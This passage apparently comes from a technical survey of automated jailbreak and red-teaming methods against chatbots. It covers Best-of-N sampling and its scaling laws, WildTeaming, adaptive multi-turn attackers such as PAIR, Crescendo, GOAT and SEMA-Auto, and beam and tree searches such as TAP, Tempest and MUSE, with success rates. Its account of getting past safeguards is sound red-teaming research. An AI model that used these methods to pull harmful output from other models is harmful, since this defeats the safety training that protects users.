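In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) used 159 harmful requests to test their attack on chatbots. For each request, the program sent up to 10,000 randomly changed copies, stopping when GPT-4o graded a reply as harmful. The researchers then checked every flagged reply by hand.

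A single unchanged request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. With up to 10,000 altered copies of the request, the success rate was 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 89% on GPT-4o. With only 100 copies, it was still 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on GPT-4o, where the run cost $9.

For most models the results were close to a power law,

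$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = a N^{-b}.$$

The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% at 100 copies and 78% at 10,000, give a $b$ of about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in $N$ then cuts $-\log(\text{ASR})$ by 47%, so the predicted success rate is about 62% at 1,000 copies and 88% at 100,000. Hughes and colleagues forecast the final success rates, after 7,200 or 10,000 samples, from the first 1,000 and were off by 4.6 percentage points on average.

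Most of the success came from changing the message rather than resending it. On the three models compared, 500 changed copies of a text request succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as 500 samples of the same text. Setting the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness in the replies, lowered the success rates on text by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points. A long prefix used as a fixed template succeeded on only 6% of requests by itself, but adding it to the randomly changed copies reduced the number needed to reach 74% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274.

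The power law comes from averaging over requests of different difficulty, as in the Beta model of Feng and colleagues. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that the same data showed an exponential for each request and a power law for the average.

After $N$ attempts, the requests on which the attack has not yet succeeded are mostly those with a chance of success per attempt below about $1/N$. If the share of requests with a chance below $x$ is proportional to $x^b$ when $x$ is small, the share on which the attack has not yet succeeded falls roughly as $N^{-b}$, a power law. The attack eventually succeeded on every request to Llama 3 8B, a 2024 Meta model, so that model had no tail of extremely hard requests and did not follow the power law.

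Later studies confirm that success keeps growing with more samples but differ on the shape of the curve. Feng and colleagues used a Beta model with a fixed exponent to predict how many attempts an attacker needs. From 200 attempts per request, they predicted that random changes would reach a 95% success rate on Llama 3.1 8B after 466 attempts; the actual number was 484.

Biroli argues that the exponent rises slowly with $N$. In this model, the logarithm of a request's success chance follows a bell curve, so there are fewer extremely hard requests than a power-law tail would imply. A power law fitted at small $N$ would then underestimate success at large $N$. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts did underestimate success for the models with the highest success rates.

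Biroli's model was fitted to at most 100 versions of each request and made successful predictions for 10,000 versions. The tests used open-weight language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the tests added noise to the language model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outside attacker can't do, but a smaller test that changed the text also supported Biroli's model.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report a larger departure. When they resampled plain requests, the unmet share fell as a power of the number of samples $k$. Strong attacks on weaker models made it fall much faster, as

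$$1 - \text{ASR}_k \sim C\, k^{-\nu} e^{-\mu k}.$$

They explain the exponential factor by assuming that the attack has some minimum chance of success on even the hardest request. Biroli suggests that the factor may only reflect the size of the test set. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once only that request is left, the unmet share has to fall exponentially.

These disagreements matter most for forecasts far beyond the tested range, which developers need because a deployed chatbot answers far more messages than any test contains. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated from the queries most likely to produce the unwanted behaviour and made successful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*,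 improved such forecasts by taking more of their samples from the harder cases, since the hardest requests determine the far end of the curve.

### Random combinations of requests and framings

Surface changes don't change the content of a request. WildTeaming, the method in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), varies how the request is presented. Its developers picked out 16,854 prompts that seemed designed to get around safeguards from two large collections of real chatbot conversations. GPT-4 identified 105,438 uses of a framing in these prompts, and the researchers grouped those uses into 5,688 distinct kinds.

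For each attempt in the main experiments, the program drew three framings at random and added a fourth that was always the same. A language model then rewrote the request to use all four. With 5,688 kinds of framing to draw from, each request has about 31 billion possible sets of three.

Before a message reached the target, one classifier rejected drafts that had drifted off topic and another rejected drafts that no longer contained a harmful request. On Vicuna 7B, this screening reduced the average number of messages needed for a success from 3.6 to 2.5 without changing the success rate.

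WildTeaming's main advantage was variety. This matters to a developer who wants training examples, because five different failures are more useful than five versions of one. On a 2023 version of GPT-4, WildTeaming succeeded on 80% of requests, against 79% for PAIR, an attack that revises its message after each failure. The researchers then measured how often each method could find one, two, three, four or five clearly different successes within 30 attempts. Averaged over those five counts, the success rate was 60% for WildTeaming and 45% for PAIR.

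Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, used a larger collection from the same project, with 50,500 requests and 13,311 framings. They count more than 8 trillion ways to combine one request with two framings. This total includes each pair of framings twice, once in each order, and ignoring order leaves about 4.5 trillion. A run of 10,000 attempts therefore tries about one in 450 million of these combinations.

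Random combination succeeded in 25% of such attempts on Mistral 7B, 18% on Llama 3.3 70B and 9% on Llama 3 70B, all open-weight models from 2023 or 2024. Using a bandit algorithm to choose the combinations raised the rate on Llama 3 70B to 45%. According to Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer*, a run of 10,000 attempts took 70 to 120 hours of GPU time, or 25 to 43 seconds per attempt.

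### What independent attempts gain and waste

If no attempt depends on another, a tester can run thousands at once. With a fixed list, every chatbot also receives the same messages, so a developer can compare two versions of a model. An adaptive attacker would send each version different messages, so a difference in the results could come from the messages or from the model. Independence also simplifies the statistics, because each attempt counts as a separate trial.

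The procedure is easy to repeat, but a prompt that draws a harmful reply once often fails to do so again. Hughes and colleagues took text prompts that had drawn a harmful reply and resent each one 100 times. On average, only about 30% of the new replies were harmful, so many of the original successes had depended on chance as well as on the prompt.

A prompt that has worked once is much more likely to work than a new one. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, successful prompts worked again 46% of the time, while more than half of the requests had still not succeeded after 100 new variations. Best-of-N jailbreaking does not exploit this, because it stops at the first success and starts from scratch on the next request.

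Suppose the bookshop's tester has 100 templates, two of which produce a spoiler half the time, while the others never do. A template chosen at random succeeds 1% of the time, so the first spoiler takes 100 attempts on average, and the second takes another 100. If the tester instead reused the template that had just worked, the second spoiler would take only two more attempts on average.

Hughes and colleagues found that requests that took many samples to succeed on one chatbot usually took many on others, with rank correlations mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. A tester could use the results from one model to decide which requests to try more times on the next. Failed replies may also show how close an attempt came, from a flat refusal to a near miss, but a random sampler doesn't use that information.

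## Choosing the next message from the chatbot's last reply

State-aware prompting uses the replies that a random sampler ignores. The attacker chooses each message according to the state of the conversation, which is whatever record of the earlier turns it works from. Zhang, in *Adaptive Multi-Turn Red-Teaming for Mental Health Adjacent Language Model Safety*, uses the term for one of four attackers in a Stanford University project. If a function $\phi$ turns the history $h_t$ into a state, the attacker policy is

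$$a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid \phi(h_t)).$$

A fixed-template attacker is the special case in which $\phi$ gives the same state whatever the chatbot replies. Otherwise, the state is usually one of these:

- **The last reply**, $\phi(h_t) = y_{t-1}$. This takes little computation, but the attacker may repeat a question that failed two turns earlier.
- **The full history**, $\phi(h_t) = h_t$. This loses nothing, but it grows with every turn.
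- **A summary**, such as a refusal level (none, partial or full) and a cooperation level (low, medium or high). These two levels give only nine states, so a tester can write a rule for each. The drawback is that the attacker treats all conversations with the same summary alike.

### Rules, language models and plans

Hand-written rules assign a kind of message to each state. In the bookshop example, one rule could be to ask about any character the chatbot has just hinted at, and another could be to change the subject after a refusal. The tester can trace every choice back to a rule, but the rules only cover situations the tester thought of.

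Other attackers give the conversation so far to a language model, which writes the next message. The model can follow up on details that no rule covers, such as the remark that readers see the doctor differently by the last page. Its choices are harder to predict and repeat, and the results depend on which model is used.

A language model can also write every message before the conversation starts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA-Auto*, call this a static attacker, and one that writes each message after reading the replies an interactive attacker. For a goal $g$,

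$$\text{static: } (a_1, \ldots, a_T) \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g), \qquad \text{interactive: } a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, h_t).$$

A static plan still produces a real conversation, because the chatbot receives its own earlier replies along with each new message. But the planned messages don't change in response to those replies. The attacker would ask about the doctor even if the chatbot had just hinted about the butler.

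A script with branches is a compromise between fixing every message in advance and choosing each one from the chatbot's last reply. The attacker in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) follows a five-turn script but can replace up to two of the messages, depending on whether the model complies or refuses.

After a refusal, the attacker can rewrite its message and send the new version in a new conversation. The target then has no record of the earlier attempt, so neither the refusal nor any partial answer can influence its next reply. If the attacker continues the same conversation, both stay in the target's input.

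### Three designs from 2023 and 2024

Three early attackers that use a language model to write their messages are still standard comparisons. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, and *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) introduced GOAT.

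| | PAIR | Crescendo | GOAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker reads | All its earlier prompts, the replies and the judge's verdicts | The last reply, its earlier questions, summaries of the replies, the judge's scores and any refusals | The full conversation and its own notes |
| What it chooses | A new version of the prompt | The next question, or a new wording of one that the target refused | One or more techniques from a list of seven, and the next message |
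| What the target receives | Only the newest prompt | The conversation without the refused questions | The full conversation without the attacker's notes |
| When it stops | At the first success or after a set number of tries | At success or after ten rounds | After five turns |

Unlike GOAT, which continues one conversation, PAIR retries one prompt. In its main experiments PAIR ran 30 separate streams of up to three tries for each goal, so its success rate is the share of goals for which at least one of up to 90 tries worked. The rate also depended on which model wrote the prompts. Against Vicuna 13B, a 2023 model, it was 88% with Mixtral as the attacker, 78% with Vicuna itself and 69% with GPT-3.5. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 did worst partly because of its safety training.

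Crescendo combines retrying and continuing. When a judge classifies a reply as a refusal, the program deletes the question from the target's history but keeps it in the attacker's, marked as refused. It can do this up to ten times.

Later versions of Crescendo use other settings. The one in *PsychoPass* (2026) allows eight turns and two withdrawn questions, and stops once the judge's score passes 0.8 out of 1. The five-turn script with branches is also called Crescendo, so results reported for Crescendo may come from quite different attackers.

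In GOAT, the attacker model writes down an observation about the last reply, a thought about its progress and a strategy before it sends each message. A judge scores the replies only after the conversation has ended, and the attack counts as a success if any reply was unsafe. By Pavlova and colleagues' count, GOAT makes a third as many language-model calls per turn as Crescendo.

### Prior knowledge, offline and online methods

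The December 2025 study by Huang and colleagues sorts attackers by how they use the target. Methods based on prior knowledge write their messages without contacting the target. Offline methods use replies the target has already given, such as those in earlier turns or existing conversations. Online methods send candidate messages to the target and learn from the results.

The researchers compared these classes on three tasks:

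- **Self-affirmation:** the chatbot should stand by its correct answers, as in the February 2024 test mentioned earlier (73 conversations).
- **Inference memory:** the chatbot should not ignore a preference that the user stated earlier (20 conversations).
- **Harmful requests:** the chatbot should not produce a given harmful text (574 texts).

The targets were five open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The offline attacker was a small language model fine-tuned on 140,000 real conversations. The researchers trained the online attackers from a model of the same size, using reinforcement learning against each target. One online attacker wrote a single message, and the other wrote two, reading the target's reply before writing the second. The table gives success rates averaged over the five targets.

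| Method | Self-affirmation | Inference memory | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing static test set | 4.4% | 25.0% | not tested |
| Language model with instructions only | 1.9% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| Offline attacker | 10.4% | 0.0% | 14.5% |
| Online attacker, one message | 41.8% | 14.6% | 76.8% |
| Online attacker, two messages | 38.7% | 19.3% | 35.0% |

The published averages for the online methods are 45%, 19% and 77%. These averages use the better of the two versions for each target, so they are slightly higher than either version achieved alone on self-affirmation. Training took a few thousand queries to the target per task. The offline attacker needed 10 to 100 times as much data, though it could reuse the same data for every task.

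Newer models rarely fail the static self-affirmation test. On inference memory, however, the static set found failures in 35% to 40% of conversations with the three smallest targets, compared with at most 25% for the online attackers. It found fewer failures than the online attackers on the two largest targets. With only 20 conversations, each one changes the rate by five percentage points, but the result is still a good reason to run an old test set before discarding it.

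These results provide little evidence about attackers like GOAT. A language model that reads the earlier replies and writes the next message counts as an offline method in this scheme, because it doesn't try out candidates for that message first. Huang and colleagues describe such attackers but didn't test one. The success of the online methods suggests that training against the target helps, but it doesn't show whether reading the target's replies during the conversation does.

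The online attacker that read an extra reply did much worse on harmful requests, scoring 35% against 77%. Huang and colleagues suggest that more messages make it harder to work out during training which one led to success. They also suspect that their starting model tended to use direct approaches rather than gradual ones.

The single-message attacker often settled on one sentence pattern. On the self-affirmation task with Qwen3 8B, training had largely found a good template for that target. Every message used this template, with a gap filled with the chatbot's earlier answer, and it worked about half the time.

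### How much reading the replies adds

Many comparisons can't show that an attacker does better by reading the chatbot's replies, though it seems obvious that it should. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% over five turns and 35% for a single turn, and credits the difference to adaptation. But five turns also give the attacker five chances. If the attempts were independent and the goals equally hard, five attempts would raise the success rate from 35% to 88% without any adaptation. The real figure for plain retries would be lower, but without that figure we can't tell how much adaptation added. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that a higher success rate may come from better-written messages, better decisions about when to retry or stop, or a larger search budget.

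PAIR's own results suggest that long chains of feedback add little. When Chao and colleagues let each stream run for up to 12 tries, successes were most likely on the first or second try, and the first try uses no feedback. This doesn't prove that feedback was useless, because the later tries were left with the harder goals. But because of this pattern, the researchers preferred many short streams to a few long ones. Beyond 50 tries, the success rate fell because the attacker model kept repeating itself.

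*M2S* (2025) combined the messages from finished multi-turn attacks into a single message and found similar or higher success rates. The original attackers evidently didn't have to lead the target through the conversation step by step, but they may still have needed its replies to work out what to write.

The most informative comparison is between SEMA-Auto, which reads the chatbot's replies, and SEMA, an earlier attacker that writes seven messages in advance. Feng and colleagues trained both against Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, and tested them on five target models with the AdvBench set of harmful requests. SEMA succeeded on 74.5% of requests on average, compared with 53.5% for the best earlier interactive attacker. SEMA-Auto succeeded on 82.6% and used an average of 2.7 turns instead of seven.

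On the Llama model, reading the replies made no real difference: SEMA-Auto scored 77.5% and SEMA 79.0%. It helped on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model that neither attacker had trained against, where SEMA-Auto scored 76.0% and SEMA 54.8%. One possible explanation is that training teaches an attacker how a familiar target tends to respond, so reading its replies adds little information. An unfamiliar target may respond in ways that the plan didn't allow for.

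Much of SEMA-Auto's advantage seems to come from stopping at the right time. The success rates count only the last reply, so a plan fails if it gets a harmful reply at turn 3 and a refusal at turn 7. On HarmBench, another set of requests, SEMA-Auto led by 15 percentage points when only the last reply counted, but by only five when a harmful reply at any turn counted. Counting every turn favours SEMA, which gets seven scored replies per request while SEMA-Auto usually stops earlier, so the benefit of adapting the messages may be somewhat larger than five points.

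Against the best-defended models, training the attacker matters more than letting it read the replies. Feng and colleagues tried eight untrained attackers, including Crescendo and GOAT, on GPT-6 Astra, and none succeeded on more than 6.3% of the requests in either set. After training against that model, SEMA succeeded on 26.4% of the HarmBench requests with its blind plans, and SEMA-Auto succeeded on 38.4%. TRACE, another interactive attacker, was also trained against GPT-6 Astra but succeeded on only 3.8%.

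### When feedback carries information

Feedback is useful only if it changes which message is best. Let $p(a, s)$ be the chance that a message of kind $a$ succeeds in state $s$. An attacker that ignores the state can do no better than the kind of message with the highest average. An attacker that knows the state can pick the best kind each time, and gains

$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_a p(a,s)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_s\left[p(a,s)\right].$$

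This is never negative, and it is zero if the same kind of message is best in every state. Suppose the bookshop's chatbot gives a hint in half of its replies, and the chance of getting a spoiler next is as follows:

| Next message | After a hint | After no hint | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 30% | 5% | 17.5% |
| New subject | 10% | 15% | 12.5% |

An attacker that always follows up succeeds 17.5% of the time. Following up after a hint and changing the subject otherwise raises that to 22.5%, so using the last reply to choose the next message adds five percentage points. An attacker that changes the subject after a hint and follows up otherwise succeeds only 7.5% of the time, which is worse than ignoring the replies.

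Even the right rule works less well when the program misidentifies the state. A word list that looks for apologies would classify "I'm sorry to spoil it, but the doctor is the thief" as a refusal. If the program gets the state wrong with probability $e$, the success rate is $22.5 - 15e$ per cent, so the attacker would do better to follow up every time when $e$ is above one third.

A crude rule, such as restating the request more plainly after every refusal, can also make the attacker's purpose easier for the target to detect with each message. In one short conversation about profanity with Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, Russinovich and colleagues found that a more explicit final message cut the estimated chance of compliance from 99.9% to less than 1%. In Zhang's project, the rule-based attacker did worse than fixed templates.

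The target's replies are also random, so the same wording can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose half of an attacker's possible wordings succeed 30% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. After one failure, the chance that the wording came from the better half falls only from 50% to 42%. After one success, it rises to 86%. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence against a wording, and an attacker that changes its approach after every refusal is mostly reacting to noise. The attacker learns more from a failure if it can find out why it happened.

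In *Reject, Remember, Retry*, Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly. Their attacker deletes an exchange from the target's history if the reply doesn't beat the highest risk score so far. It then adds the failed attempt and the reason it failed to a short summary that only the attacker can read. They compared four versions on two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, with five runs per goal and at most 20 queries per run.

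| What the attacker does with failed exchanges | Best-of-five rate |
|---|---|
| Leaves them in the conversation and keeps a summary | 35.6% |
| Deletes them and forgets them | 36.1% |
| Deletes them, reads the full remaining history and the reason for each failure | 48.3% |
| Deletes them and keeps a summary with the reasons | 51.1% |

Knowing why earlier messages had failed raised the attacker's success rate by 12 to 15 percentage points with the same query budget, so extra tries can't explain the gain. It made little difference whether the attacker got this information from a summary or alongside the full history. The size of the gain is uncertain because half of each average comes from a set of only 15 tasks. Novikova and colleagues suggest that providers could weaken such attacks by keeping their own record of refused exchanges, which the attacker couldn't delete.

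The judge's numerical score was much less informative than its reasons. On HarmBench, conversations that scored above 20 on a scale of 0 to 100 were two to five times as likely to succeed later, but scores further above 20 hardly improved the odds. On the other set of tasks, the score predicted later success about as well as chance.

Relying on small differences in the score was even counterproductive. The program accepted only replies that scored higher than the previous best, so a conversation that scored above 80 without succeeding had almost no room to improve, and the program used the remaining tries on deletions. Of these conversations, 8.7% later succeeded, compared with 18.8% of those whose best score was between 40 and 60. The researchers propose rejecting a reply only if its score drops back into the lowest band, but they haven't tested this.

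## Beam search and tree search over conversations

Greedy selection commits to one reply per turn, so it can discard the best conversation on the first turn. Suppose the bookshop's tester allows two turns, with two candidate messages at each. If the tester first asks whether the ending is a surprise, the chatbot hints that the culprit is someone readers trust, but then declines to say more about the plot. If the tester instead asks who the main characters are, the chatbot gives a harmless list. One follow-up, about who needed money, then gets the reply that the doctor did, which is why she stole the necklace.

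| Opening | Score | Follow-up 1 | Follow-up 2 | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the ending a surprise? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Who are the main characters? | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Greedy selection keeps the first opening, because it scores 1 and the other scores 0, and ends with a worst severity of 1. A beam search of width 2 keeps both openings, tries two follow-ups to each and ends with a worst severity of 2, but it uses six target replies instead of four.

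### The algorithm and its cost

The beam width $B$ is the number of partial conversations that the program keeps after each turn. Every turn has five steps:

1. For each kept conversation, the attacker draws $N$ candidate messages. At the first turn there is only one conversation to extend, the empty one.
2. The program sends each message to the target on top of that conversation's own history.
3. The judge scores each reply.
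4. The program ranks all the extended conversations by their maximum severity so far, and breaks ties by cumulative severity, the sum of the scores.
5. It keeps the top $B$ and drops the rest.

With $B = 1$, this is greedy selection. The ranking rule places a conversation with scores of 0, 2 and 0 above one with scores of 1, 1 and 1, even though the first has a lower total.

When beam search ranks conversations by their maximum score, a conversation's ranking score can never fall. If an opening scores 1, all its extensions have a maximum of at least 1, even if the chatbot has refused everything since. With four candidates per conversation, those extensions can fill both places in a beam of width 2, so an opening that scored 0 has only one turn to catch up before it can be dropped.

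The first turn takes $N$ target replies and each later turn takes up to $BN$, which gives a total of

$$N + (T-1)BN.$$

With $N = 4$, $B = 2$ and $T = 3$, beam search requires 4 + 8 + 8 = 20 replies, compared with 12 for greedy selection. Following every branch would require 4 + 16 + 64 = 84. Because the target has to process the conversation history for each reply, beam search involves 44 message-and-reply pairs in total and greedy selection 24. The eight candidates at a turn can run in parallel, so the wider search doesn't have to take longer. One of the four attackers in Zhang's project is a beam search of this general kind.

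### Beams over tokens and prompts

Some attacks use beam search without holding a conversation. BEAST, which Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, searches for a string to add to the end of a request, building it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it holds $k_1$ partial strings, samples $k_2$ possible next tokens for each from the target's predictions, and keeps the best $k_1$ of the $k_1 \times k_2$ results.

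BEAST scores a string by how likely it makes the model to begin its reply with a particular compliant opening, which is what Lin and colleagues call a proxy goal, and it doesn't use a judge during the search. This scoring requires the model's token probabilities, so BEAST can't attack a chatbot that returns only text. On Vicuna 7B, a 2023 model, BEAST succeeded on 89% of requests with one minute of computation each, while the best alternative reached 46% in the same time. The researchers counted a reply as a success if it contained no refusal phrases, which is a lenient test.

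*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) presents Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which searches over complete prompts. TAP extends PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites one prompt. The attacker model writes four new versions of each prompt in the tree, and an evaluator model deletes any that change the original request. The target answers the remaining prompts, each in a new conversation. The evaluator grades the replies from 1 to 10, and the program keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts for the next round. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes TAP as a beam search over prompts.

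These settings allow up to 340 queries per request over ten rounds, but TAP stops at the first success and usually needs far fewer. Mehrotra and colleagues tested it on 50 requests, using GPT-4 both to guide the search and to count the successes. The table gives success rates and the average number of queries to the target.

| Target (year) | TAP | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 90%, 28.8 | 60%, 39.6 |
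| GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | 84%, 22.5 | 44%, 47.1 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 94%, 16.2 | 78%, 40.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 60%, 116.2 | 24%, 55.0 |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 4%, 66.4 | 0%, 60.0 |

To find out which parts of TAP mattered, the researchers removed one at a time in tests on GPT-4 Turbo. Removing branching cut the success rate from 84% to 48%, even though this version could restart up to 40 times and so averaged more queries (33.1) than the full attack. This is fairly good evidence that branching helped for reasons other than extra tries.

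Without the check for off-topic prompts, TAP succeeded on 72% of requests and needed 55.4 queries on average. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that off-topic prompts can fill all ten places and displace useful ones. The difference in success is only six requests out of 50, so the reduction in queries is the clearer result.

### Trees of whole conversations

Zhou and Arel (2025), in *Tempest*, applied beam search to conversations of up to five turns. A judge grades each reply from 0 to 10, and the program keeps the conversations with the highest total scores. It also collects partial successes from every branch and gives them to the attacker model, so messages in one conversation can reuse what worked in another. Zhou and Arel credit an AI system called Zochi with the idea, the experiments and the writing.

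Tempest drops conversations whose scores remain at 0. In the bookshop example, applying this rule after the first turn would discard the question about the characters, and the search would end at a score of 1 whatever its width.

The researchers compared Tempest with Crescendo and GOAT, which each follow one conversation at a time. They used the 100 requests in the JailbreakBench test set and a judge based on GPT-4. GOAT did better than Crescendo, and the table lists its success rates alongside Tempest's, with the number of queries.

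| Target | Tempest, one run | GOAT, one attempt | GOAT, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100%, 44 | 56%, 6 | 92%, 60 |
| GPT-4 | 97%, 48 | 47%, 6 | 88%, 60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92%, 52 | 55%, 6 | 91%, 60 |

The single Tempest attempt that Zhou and Arel emphasise contains several conversations. Tempest leads GOAT by 37 to 50 percentage points when GOAT gets one attempt, but by only 1 to 9 when GOAT gets ten. The query counts also measure different things, since GOAT's 60 queries are its full budget and Tempest's counts are averages for successful attacks. GOAT would have needed fewer than 60 if it had stopped at its first success.

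Increasing the number of branches from one to five raised Tempest's success rate on GPT-4 from 41% to 97%. Simply making more attempts could explain much of this increase. If each branch succeeded independently 41% of the time and all requests were equally hard, at least one of five would succeed 93% of the time. Real requests differ in difficulty, so five separate attempts would succeed less often than that, but the experiment didn't include separate attempts for comparison.

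All three targets date from before 2025. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (2025) ran the attack on ten newer models, with up to six branches and about 97 queries per request. It succeeded on 96% to 100% of requests against six models and on 42% to 78% against the other four. The success rate against Kimi K2 fell from 97% to 42% when the model reasoned before answering.

DeepSeek V3.1 both wrote the attacks and graded the replies. A second judge, Llama Guard 3, gave a different verdict on 21% of a sample of 500 conversations. Young didn't test a simpler attacker, so we can't tell how many of the successes required tree search. Franco's tests showed that the best-defended models of 2026 resist tree search much better.

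Trees have a further use in training, since *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* uses branching conversations to teach an attacker model.

### Separating the tree from the ranking

A beam search keeps several conversations open and ranks them. Jao and Lampinen measured the effects of these two features separately by running one version that randomly chose which conversations to keep. Every version kept four conversations, tried two messages in each and ran for twelve turns, producing 96 target replies. The targets were three Gemma 3 models from 2025, and the searches looked for 18 kinds of unwanted behaviour, including flattery and blackmail.

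The baseline was Petri, an auditing tool in which a language model follows one conversation and decides when to go back to an earlier turn. Petri got as many tokens as the beam search. A judge scored every reply from 0 to 1, and the table gives the highest score in each audit, averaged over behaviours and repeated runs.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
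| Beam search, random survivors | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam search, expected-value probe | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Beam search, maximum-value probe | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beam search, language-model judge | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Most of the gain over Petri came without ranking. Keeping conversations at random beat Petri by 0.15 to 0.24, and choosing them with a probe added another 0.06 to 0.10. Ranking by the judge also helped on the two smaller models, but on the largest its advantage over random choice (0.04 ± 0.07) could be due to chance. Part of the lead over Petri may come from using the highest score as the measure, because that score tends to rise with the number of replies, and runs that use the same number of tokens can produce different numbers of replies. The comparison between random and ranked selection doesn't have this problem.

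A probe is a linear formula that takes the target's activations as input. Jao and Lampinen trained probes to estimate a conversation's value, which is its current score plus 0.9 times the value of its continuation. When there are several possible continuations, the maximum-value version uses the highest of their values and the expected-value version uses the average.

In the bookshop tree, the opening about the ending has a value of 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, whether we use maximum or expected value. The opening about the characters has a maximum value of 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so a search that ranked by maximum value would find the spoiler even with a width of 1. Its expected value is only 0.9, because one of the two follow-ups scores 0, so a search of width 1 that ranked by expected value would wrongly pick the opening about the ending, as greedy selection does. In the experiment, the choice between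 maximum and expected value made a clear difference only on the smallest model.

The language-model judge that ranked conversations also had to predict how the target would behave in later turns. None of the versions ranked conversations by how severe the replies had been so far, so the results don't show how well that simpler rule works.

The judge needed 288 extra calls per audit, while a probe uses numbers that the target already computes. An outside tester of a closed chatbot can't read those numbers and would need the judge. Probes trained on audits of the 4B model also worked on larger models. On Gemma 4 31B they reached 0.79, compared with 0.68 for random survivors.

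### Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search never goes back to a conversation it has dropped. Monte Carlo tree search can, because it keeps the whole tree and repeats four steps:

1. **Selection:** starting from the root, the program follows the most promising branch until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. **Expansion:** it adds a new message and reply there.
3. **Simulation:** it continues the conversation to see how it turns out.
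4. **Backpropagation:** it uses the result to update the record of every branch on the path.

The program has to balance exploiting branches that have done well against exploring branches it has hardly tried. A common rule, called UCT, chooses the message type $a$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{Q(h,a)}{n(h,a)} + \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\ln n(h)}{n(h,a)}}.$$

Here $h$ is the history, $n(h)$ is the number of visits to it, $n(h,a)$ is the number of times the program has tried $a$ there, and $Q(h,a)$ is the total reward from those tries. The first term is the average reward. The second is large for options with few tries, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

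Suppose one opening has led to a spoiler in three of ten tries and another in neither of two tries. With $\lambda = 1$, the first scores 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80 and the second scores 0 + 1.11 = 1.11, so the program tries the second again. After two more failures, the first opening is slightly ahead, and the program returns to it. With $\lambda = 0$, it would never have tried the second opening again.

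*MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to conversations. Each branch is a type of conversational move, and an attacker model writes the message. After every turn, the program also asks the target the original harmful question, following the conversation so far, and GPT-4o grades the answer. The program doesn't add that answer to the history. This check shows directly whether the conversation has made the target more likely to comply, but it requires a second reply from the target at every turn.

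On the HarmBench requests, MUSE succeeded 24% of the time on GPT-4o, 6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 78.5% on Qwen2.5 7B, all models from 2024. It averaged 38% across five targets, compared with 21% for the best earlier conversational attack tested. Human assessors agreed with the GPT-4o judge 89% of the time. Removing any one of the three families of moves lowered the success rate on Llama 3 8B from 36% to about 30%. Yan and colleagues did not compare the tree search with a simpler search over the same moves, so it is unclear how much the tree itself contributed.

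Kov, an earlier system by Moss (2024), uses Monte Carlo tree search to find strings to add to a request, so it is closer to BEAST than to MUSE. It optimises the strings on an open-weight model and occasionally sends the results to a closed one. The reward is the average score that OpenAI's moderation system gives the closed model's reply across eleven categories of harm.

With ten queries to GPT-3.5, Kov succeeded on all five requests in the test. Three of the requests succeeded unaltered, and an existing string-based attack succeeded on four. Kov failed on the November 2023 version of GPT-4.

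Simulation is the computationally demanding part of these methods, because every continued conversation requires more target replies. *LLaVAShield* (2025), which searches conversations that include images, limits each simulation to a few turns and uses the last score as the reward. Kov avoids simulated continuations by estimating future rewards with the open-weight model. Jao and Lampinen propose using a probe for most branches and simulating only those with similar estimates, but they haven't tested this. They also point out that a beam search needs a predictable amount of computation and runs its branches in parallel, while Monte Carlo methods have to run largely in sequence.

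### When looking ahead pays

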